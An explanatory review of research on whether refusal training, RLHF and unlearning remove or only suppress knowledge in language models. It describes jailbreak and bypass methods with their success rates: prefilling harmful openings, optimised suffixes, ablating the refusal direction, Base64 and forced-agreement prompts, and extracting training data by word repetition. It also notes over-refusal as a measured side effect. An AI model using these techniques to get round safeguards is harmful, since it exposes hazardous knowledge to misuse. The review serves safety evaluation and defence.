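# Prompt-only recovery of suppressed knowledge as a test of how deep safety training goes

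## Stored knowledge, access to it, and training that withholds it

Prompt-only recovery tests a language model's safety training by changing only the model's input, not its weights, and checking whether knowledge that had disappeared from its answers comes back. Developers use safety training to make a model withhold certain information, such as help with building a weapon. From the outside, a model that has lost the information can look identical to one that still has it and withholds it. The difference matters because anyone who finds the right prompt can get information that is still in the model.

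### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. As the model processes a prompt (its input text), each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the prompt.

In pretraining, the long first stage, the model adjusts its weights to predict an enormous body of text. Nobody enters facts by hand. They get in because a model predicts the end of "The World Health Organization was founded in" better if something in its weights favours 1948. The classic account of where such facts sit comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains a feed-forward block whose output is roughly

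FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the activation arriving at the block, the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are weights, and f is a simple function that turns the match between x and a key into a coefficient. When x matches a key strongly, the block adds a large amount of the corresponding value to its output. The paper conjectures that keys detect patterns in the text and that values favour the tokens likely to follow. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists this as a hypothesis. But it shows how knowledge could stay stored while becoming inaccessible. A value can remain unchanged in the weights while the inputs that used to reach it no longer match its key.

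A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, and safety training need not be the cause. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original page, and as known only if the model answered all four of their questions about it, in two phrasings and both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. In one of their examples, a model may complete a sentence saying that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. A helpful prompt can also raise the score of a model that was never trained to withhold knowledge,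 so a careful experimenter will also try the changed prompt on the model from before that training.

### What the training sets out to do

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, describe the usual sequence, in which the model imitates good answers, a separate reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model is then trained to increase the reward. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the chosen and rejected answers directly. None of these objectives measures what knowledge the weights contain, so a model could score perfectly by refusing every dangerous request while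 retaining everything it had learned.

Unlearning, which has a more ambitious goal, is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge and keep the rest. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning improves safety because users who trick a model out of its refusals still can't get hazardous knowledge that the model lacks. Unlearning is usually considered successful if the resulting model behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. A model trained that way also serves as a never-trained control. Because it never saw the forget set, attacking it shows what the attack yields when there is nothing to recover.

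Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put removal in formal terms. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the initial training, and U the unlearning process. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

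that is, if the unlearned weights and the answer share no information. Someone with complete access to those weights could then do no better than toss a coin. Not all work under the name of unlearning aims this high. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish a "heuristic" kind that tries only to produce a model that refuses to generate the forget set, which is hard to tell apart from refusal training.

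### Three hypotheses about a model that stops answering

If a model stops answering a set of questions after training, the knowledge may be gone from the weights (removal), partly degraded (damage), or intact but with its usual path to the output blocked (suppression). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes nearly the same distinction between true forgetting, attenuation of the model's internal representations, and behavioural suppression. It classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression.

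In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier version of this question. They asked whether fine-tuning deletes an old capability, amplifies a different one, or adds a small transformation on top of the old one, which they called a wrapper. They built or trained abilities into small transformers, such as counting a given letter in a string, and then fine-tuned the models on a related task. They mostly found wrappers, and could restore the old ability by pruning a few weights or neurons or by training for a few more steps. Counting letters is very different from virology, so these results make suppression plausible in large models but don't establish it.

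The hypotheses predict different results for three kinds of intervention: rewording the question, editing the activations while the model runs, and fine-tuning briefly on other material.

| | Reworded question | Edited activation | Short fine-tune on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No better than the never-trained control | No better than the control | No better than the control after the same fine-tune |
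| Damage | Some answers return | Some answers return, short of the old score | A partial return; the rest needs reteaching |
| Suppression | Answers return if the wording avoids the block | Close to full return if the edit hits the block | Close to full return within a few steps |

The fine-tuning data must exclude the facts being tested, because training on them would teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore split the unlearned facts into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, then train on one and test on the other. If unlearning only hid the facts, training on the first group should also expose the second, whereas if it removed them, the training data could not restore the tested facts.

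Real models may not fit a single row. Training could remove some facts and only suppress others, and the average score would then look the same as if training had damaged all of them equally. Only results for individual questions can distinguish these cases.

### The inference and its premise

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind the test in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, writing that methods that leave the weights unchanged "can only access knowledge that was preserved in model weights". If the weights are exactly as training left them, and a new input leads the model to answer correctly more often than guessing would explain, then the weights already held the answers.

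The argument has a gap because information in an output can come from the weights or the input, and holding the weights fixed rules out new information only from the weights. The inference also requires the premise that the input did not supply the answer.

Sometimes a correct answer comes from the prompt rather than from knowledge stored in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text about dual-use biology. These models did well on an "open-book" test, but this was not recovery, because the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Injected information is harder to recognise when the prompt looks innocent, as Feng and colleagues argue can happen with a long machine-optimised prefix.

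Even when a model's weights held the answer, they may not have stored it directly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often reconstruct a forgotten fact by reasoning from related ones. For example, a model might lose a novelist's birthplace but retain where her brother was born and that they were born in the same village. Whether the model recalls the answer or infers it hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, since the answer comes out either way, but it matters a good deal to someone judging whether an unlearning method erased the fact it targeted.

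### Four meanings of "deep"

Researchers often describe safety training as shallow or deep, but they use these terms for at least four different things. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) groups several of these together: changes confined to the first few output tokens, to a small fraction of neurons, or to a single direction in the activations, and safety that ten adversarial training examples can undo.

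Depth can mean how many output tokens the training affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models with and without safety training and found that their predictions differed mainly over the opening tokens of a reply. They also tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had been pretrained but had no safety training. It gave harmful output for 68.6% of test instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to open with an apology. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training would affect mainly the opening tokens. A base model already continues a long harmful opening with more harmful text, and under the paper's assumptions this leaves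 the training signal at later positions very weak. Different training can increase this kind of depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that with a staged training schedule, average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, measured as a difference in log-probability.

Depth can also mean how far inside the network the change reaches. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure this by transplanting activations. They run the original model, the one from before unlearning, on a question. At one layer they replace its activations with those of a donor model reading the same text, and they record how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. With the never-trained control as donor, the drop at layer l is Cₗ, which shows how much that layer contributed that the control lacks.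 With the unlearned model as donor, the drop is Uₗ. The score for a question is

Σₗ Cₗ · clip(Uₗ / Cₗ, 0, 1) / Σₗ Cₗ

summed over the layers where Cₗ exceeds a small threshold. If the knowledge is intact, the original model can still decode it from the transplanted activations, Uₗ is near zero, and so is the score. If unlearning has erased the knowledge to the level of the control, the score is 1. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had never seen half of the forget set, and got between 0.46 and 0.50.

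"Deep" can also refer to how many kinds of input the training covers. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusals carried over well between languages but often failed when a request was rephrased in the past tense. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning in one language spread unevenly to others, and most strongly to languages of the same family and script.

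Finally, depth can mean how much further training the effect survives. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the material left out of their pretraining.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Łucki and colleagues examined one that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts activations on hazardous text. When they tried to read answers directly from its intermediate layers, they did little better than chance at any layer, which suggests that the suppression was deep. However, it looked shallow when they fine-tuned the model on ten examples from the retain set, which restored most of its score. Rewording a question directly tests only the range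 of inputs the training covers, while writing the first words of the reply also tests token depth. Both methods give only indirect evidence about the network's interior or its resistance to further training.

### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of questions. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-choice questions, used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and left out the most sensitive material. A harmless invented example in the same format is: "Which part of an animal cell produces most of its ATP? (A) Golgi apparatus (B) mitochondrion (C) lysosome (D) nucleolus." The usual scoring method counts whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse does not by itself lower the score.

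Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Over 1,273 questions, chance moves that score by about 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), so 30% is already a little better than luck. But a model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A control model that was never trained on the relevant knowledge gives a better baseline, and their filtered models come close to being one.

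Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built that control into *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs and then used an unlearning method to erase 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. An invented example in this style is the question "What did the father of the novelist Oriel Tambrandt do for a living?" with the answer "He repaired church organs." Since the authors do not exist, pretraining cannot have taught the model about them, so a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors is a true control. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses such models to approximate ideal unlearning. The baseline is above zero even here. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers before it had seen any of the authors, and 0.98 after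 fine-tuning.

### A worked example

Łucki and colleagues tested an RMU model that scored about 64% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and about 30% after it. When they put an optimised prefix, a string of tokens found by automated search, in front of each question, the score rose to about 54%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. On that assumption, the model could produce 52% of the answers before unlearning, 7% after it, and 39% with the prefix. The prefix therefore recovered about seven-tenths of the answers lost to unlearning.

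If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the model could reach 54% only if the prompt supplied answers or pushed it towards some trick for choosing among the options. Choosing by length alone would raise a model's score from 30% to 46%, two-thirds of the observed gain. Giving the same prompt to a never-trained control would show whether the prompt did either. If the control also rises to about 54%, the result is no evidence of what unlearning left behind. If it stays near 30%, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

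The remaining ten points, between 54% and 64%, could reflect damage, meaning that unlearning destroyed the knowledge, or suppression, meaning that the knowledge remains but this particular prompt failed to recover it. A single score cannot distinguish the two, but a stronger recovery method can. If any method returns the model to 64% without teaching it the answers, the knowledge was still there and the prompt failed to recover it. Fine-tuning the same model on ten examples raised its score to 61.6%, so damage can explain at most 2.4 of the ten points, provided those examples taught the model nothing about the questions.

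## What prompts recover after refusal training and RLHF

Refusal training and RLHF target only what a model writes, while unlearning targets what it knows, so prompt-only recovery should work after refusal training and RLHF if it works anywhere. By the end of 2024, several groups had shown that it does, using quite different methods. People often also take these results to show that such training changes only a model's manner, but the evidence for that broader claim is much weaker.

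### What preference training rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the steps of RLHF into equations. The reward model r learns to predict which of two answers to a prompt x, y₁ or y₂, people will prefer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Further training then adjusts the language model π to maximise

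E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, the model before this last stage of training. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Developers include the term because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

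This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal RLHF therefore takes the reference model and scales each answer's probability up or down according to its reward. Two answers with the same reward get the same scaling, and the odds between them stay exactly as they were.

Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous question 10% of the time, answers it correctly 60% of the time and answers it wrongly 30% of the time. The graders score refusals high and both kinds of answer equally low, and the gap in reward multiplies the odds of refusing by 10,000. After training, the model refuses 99.9% of the time. In the remaining 0.1%, it is still right twice as often as it is wrong, because the objective did not change that ratio.

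Real training never quite reaches this solution, and because it changes weights that many answers share, it could damage knowledge by accident. But the training objective doesn't reward such damage, and some versions even reward preserving knowledge. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that the objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included a term for predicting pretraining text well.

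Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

L = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight, σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is β times an answer's log-ratio. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the weight starts at 0.5. Once r̂_w exceeds r̂_l by 5, the weight is 0.007 and the pair has almost no further effect. If the preferred answer is a refusal, the training signal therefore fades once the model favours refusing by a large margin, regardless of what its parameters still encode about the question.

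DPO does lower the probability of the rejected text, which looks like pressure to forget it. Qi and colleagues show how little has to change to satisfy that pressure. The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) · π(h₂, h₃, …|x, h₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. If training pushes the first token's probability to zero, the reply's probability is also zero, even if the model would always complete the reply once someone supplied that token.

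### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tested whether the chat models of the time had taken this shortcut. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran the pairs through the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At each position k of the answer they compared the two versions' predictions for the next token:

D_k = KL(π_aligned(·|x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(·|x, y₍<k₎)) = Σ_v π_aligned(v|x, y₍<k₎) · log[π_aligned(v|x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v|x, y₍<k₎)]

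Here y₍<k₎ is the answer so far and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. A value of zero would mean the training after pretraining made no difference at that point. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and far lower after that. The refusals were also stereotyped, and Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. RLHF scores replies that the model generates itself, and once nearly all of these open with an apology, training rarely includes a harmful reply that is already under way.

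This explains why prefilling works. If safety training mainly changed the predictions at the first few positions, then writing those tokens for the model bypasses the change, and the model predicts the rest much as its base version would. Given five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases, up from about zero. Ten tokens raised the rate to 51.5% and forty to 57.0%, compared with 68.6% for the base model given only the instructions. But forty tokens of a harmful answer can supply part of the content, so the five-token result is better evidence about what the weights contain.

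Other methods avoid the opening refusal less directly. An optimised suffix is like an optimised prefix but comes after the question. It is usually found by searching for the string that makes an agreeable opening most likely, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the same instructions. Varying the random sampling settings without changing the prompt succeeded on 54.9%, because with enough samples some reply will not start with an apology.

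### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal inside the network. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, and took the difference of the averages:

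r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Every layer and token position yields its own candidate for r, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a validation set. They then removed it from every activation in the network:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀx is the amount of the activation x that lies along it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the edit their refusal rates fell and they produced unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect, and Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

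The edit had little effect on most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit. So refusal in these models was largely separable from knowledge, as we would expect if safety training suppresses knowledge. However, scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

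Arditi and colleagues also tested how prompts affect the direction r in Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful instructions produced activations that pointed strongly along r, and adding a random suffix made little difference. An optimised suffix of the same length reduced the activations along r to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to r had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The suffix had roughly the same effect as the edit, but this was only one suffix on one small model. Multiple-choice tests may accidentally do something similar. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which re-extracted the direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reports that having to answer with a letter suppresses refusal on WMDP.

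Refusal now seems too complex to be explained by a single direction in a model's activations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 that found families of directions that can control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can stop a model refusing while its activations still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Removing one direction may therefore leave parts of the refusal mechanism in place, but these findings don't support the idea that refusal training erases facts.

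### Why ordinary prompts got through

Prefilling and activation edits require more control over a model than most users have. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested what someone could get GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to do through a chat window alone. They proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

One reason prompts can get past safety training is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. For example, a prompt may instruct the model to begin with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, but once the model has followed it, pretraining makes a refusal very unlikely. The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it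 in that format. The main example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

The main test used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. For some attacks, Wei and colleagues also ran a control that kept the prompt's form but changed the part that was supposed to make the attack work.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
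| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: asks for "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

With only 32 requests, 22% is seven successes and 6% is two, so any single row is weak evidence. The evidence for the combinations is stronger. On 317 further requests that weren't used to design the attacks, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

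Base64 prompts failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its replies to them were too confused to classify. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack, and a prompt may fail because the model can't decode the question rather than because it doesn't know the answer. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its accuracy, so their figures measure how often the model stopped refusing, and only indirectly how much it knew.

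### Memorised text from ChatGPT

A study of memorised text avoids both the grading problem and the worry about injected information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to make gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, recite its pretraining data word for word. OpenAI keeps that data secret, so they assembled nine terabytes of public text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched that text. They chose that length because recent news articles, apart from direct quotations, shared no run of more than 25 tokens with older training data.

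When researchers asked the model to continue random snippets, it appeared to have memorised almost nothing. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to passages identified as memorised, against 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model. When they asked it to repeat one word over and over, it often switched to other text after a few hundred repetitions. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was verbatim training data, and the rate of memorised output rose about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including people's contact details, a bitcoin address and over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service.

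The passages very likely came from the model's weights, since a prompt made of one repeated word doesn't contain a page of legal text, and a bitcoin address is too long to guess. The result also shows that training can suppress knowledge without making the model refuse. Chat training had taught the model to answer as an assistant instead of continuing whatever text it saw, and this hid most of the text it had memorised.

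The method was little use for finding a particular fact, since the attacker couldn't choose which passage would appear. It worked only on this model among the production systems that Nasr and colleagues tested. It also concerns exact strings, and a model could in principle keep those while losing facts it holds in a looser form, or lose the strings while keeping the facts.

### Making a base model act aligned

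If training can hide what a model knows without removing it, a prompt alone should be able to do the same. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by first measuring how much chat training had changed models, then trying to reproduce the change in base models with a prompt.

Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions. At every position, they gave the base version the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the token that the chat model had picked. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In this and two other pairs of models, fewer than 8% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of those were words such as "However" and "cannot". The gap between the models shrank as the reply went on. Qi and colleagues later found that the gap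 also shrank on harmful text.

The prompt consisted of general instructions and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. In one example, the reply to a morally dubious question was sympathetic but declined to go along with it. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Model | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
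| Llama-2-7B base, three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B base, eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B after RLHF | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B base, three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B after RLHF | 4.67 | 5.00 |

Prompting didn't change the base models' weights, so they kept all their dangerous knowledge. Yet with eight examples in the prompt, the 7B model looked almost as safe as its RLHF counterpart. A model's behaviour on ordinary requests therefore doesn't show whether training has removed dangerous knowledge.

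### Why refusal turns out shallow, and whether it has to

Work from 2026 has turned to why training produces shallow refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes it to the gradient, which determines how far each training example moves the weights. If the model already gives the next token of a refusal probability p, the gradient on that token's score is p − 1. Its size is therefore 0.99 when p = 0.01, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. A base model already tends to finish a refusal once it has begun, so training mostly teaches it to begin one. The proof assumes that p gets close to 1 at later positions. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the measured average was closer to 0.5, which suggests that the gradient shrinks at those positions but doesn't vanish.

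The same tendency allows another attack, in which someone inserts a short harmful phrase in the middle of a refusal. The model may continue from the phrase even after many tokens of refusing. Counting how many opening tokens the training protects would miss this weakness.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models with no safety training already refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one dataset. With the weights frozen, Yu and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that would refuse on its own while the rest of the network complied. They found sets of under 1% of the neurons that refused every request, while the remaining neurons refused none. Switching off the chosen neurons in Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful answers on a separate benchmark from 48% to 91%, and switching off the same number at random had a much smaller effect.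 Because the search selected neurons for producing refusals, it might have partly created this behavior rather than found it, and independent searches agreed on only 26% of their components. Still, when Yu and colleagues confined safety training to one such set, harmfulness was on average 63% lower than with ordinary safety training. If so small a part of the network is enough, training a model to refuse need not do much to disturb the facts stored elsewhere.

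The method of training matters too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from three base models and compared imitation of safe answers, imitation with written reasoning before the decision, and ORPO, a relative of DPO. On 2,000 adversarial requests, the attack success rates were:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
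| Imitation | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

Plain imitation training helped surprisingly little against adversarial wording, and it left Llama-3.1-8B refusing 59.6% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the refusals were tied to surface features of the prompt. Preference training did much better, but it needed pairs of answers and so used a different dataset, which may explain some of the gap. Inside the models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

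Developers can train a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions. The rate of harmful continuations after a forty-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also improved resistance to prefilling.

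Retraining probably strengthened the model's refusals without removing the underlying knowledge. The 256 training examples are unlikely to have erased what the model knew about 330 other instructions, and an optimised suffix still succeeded on 18.4% of those instructions. Someone who tried only prefilling on the retrained model would recover almost nothing and could easily mistake better suppression for removal.

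Models already seem to have some of what deeper refusal would require. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the reply had gone. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its activations indicate that the answer is harmful.

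In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have models use the decisive opening tokens of each reply to assess the user's intent and write down a decision to comply or refuse. They train that decision with reinforcement learning. They report that current models reliably refuse direct harmful requests but fail far more often when an attacker spreads the request over a conversation. Across five benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed safe in an average of 59.9% of such conversations before this training, and in 92.9% after the version that was most effective for that model. The trained model stayed safe in only 71.1% of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, and it refused 21.6% of harmless requests on one test, up from 10.0%.

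### More than a change of style

These studies show that a good deal of knowledge survives refusal training and RLHF, since anything a prompt recovers must still have been in the weights, but they don't show how much. Measuring the share that survived would require asking the base model the same questions and checking which answers the trained model had lost. Nasr and colleagues could not do that for ChatGPT, and the jailbreak studies mostly tested whether a model would answer at all.

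These results also don't show that post-training changes only style. Lin and colleagues favour something close to that view, but their measure counts tokens, and one token can reverse an answer. In one of their own examples, the base version of Mistral-7B, with their prompt, correctly reported that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the fine-tuned version began its reply with "No". Their comparison also gives the base model everything the chat model has written so far, which may steer it towards the same content.

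They also cite larger changes. When one research group fine-tuned Llama-13B to follow instructions, the model's MMLU score fell from 42.5 to 30.3. With different training data, its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 36.9 to 2.8. It's unclear from the scores alone whether the model lost the ability or the new format made it harder to reach. Either way, the training did more than add polite phrases. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that training with reasoning changed how the network arrives at a refusal as well as how often it refuses.

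Ulurmak and Kurban are cautious for similar reasons. Safety training may change outputs without fully changing the underlying representations, but they treat this as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions that nobody has settled in general. There is much better evidence on the separate question of whether dangerous facts are still in the weights. Most of that evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, but the argument from the training objective doesn't depend on a model's age.

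### When a product refuses

Nearly all of this reasoning concerns a model on its own. A commercial product may also filter the user's message, add the company's instructions, and filter the reply before the user sees it. Wei and colleagues distinguish such filters from safety training. The distinction matters when a prompt fails, because a filter may have caught the question or the answer, the company's instructions may have made the model more careful, or the model may have refused. The knowledge could be intact in each case.

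For a product with both filters, the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

P(success) = P(question passes) × P(model answers) × P(answer passes)

If a prompt works half the time on the bare model and each of two filters catches 90% of what reaches it, the success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A tester who made 200 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no success at all. In that case, the tester couldn't tell from the outside whether the filters had blocked the material or the model had never learned it.

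Instructions alone can have a large effect. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, then tested the same modified weights with and without the model's default system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation. The model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it.

A success through the same product is more informative. Filters can block an answer but don't normally supply one, so a correct answer that wasn't provided by the prompt or a search tool must have come from the model. Even then, the success rate depends as much on the filters as on the model. Wei and colleagues note that a filter that can't decode Base64 won't recognise a harmful request written in it. A company can also quickly add a filter that stops a known attack without changing the model's weights. To learn about the weights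 from a failed prompt, a tester needs access to the model without the filters and a record of any instructions that came before the question.

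## What prompts recover after unlearning

After unlearning, prompts have recovered most of the lost answers from some models and almost none from others, depending mainly on the unlearning method. Training with each method changes the network differently, so any knowledge that survives is likely to be blocked in a different way.

### RMU: scrambling activations

Li and colleagues released RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, along with WMDP. RMU never trains on the test questions. For biology, its forget set consists of research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and its retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Let h(t) be the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads token t, and h₀(t) the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

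L = E_forget[ mean over t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ mean over t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that is fixed during training, c sets the target's length, and α balances the two terms. The forget term pushes the activation of every token in hazardous text towards one meaningless vector. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

Li and colleagues applied this loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, and changed only the feed-forward weights of layers 5 to 7. The model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B's WMDP-Bio score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

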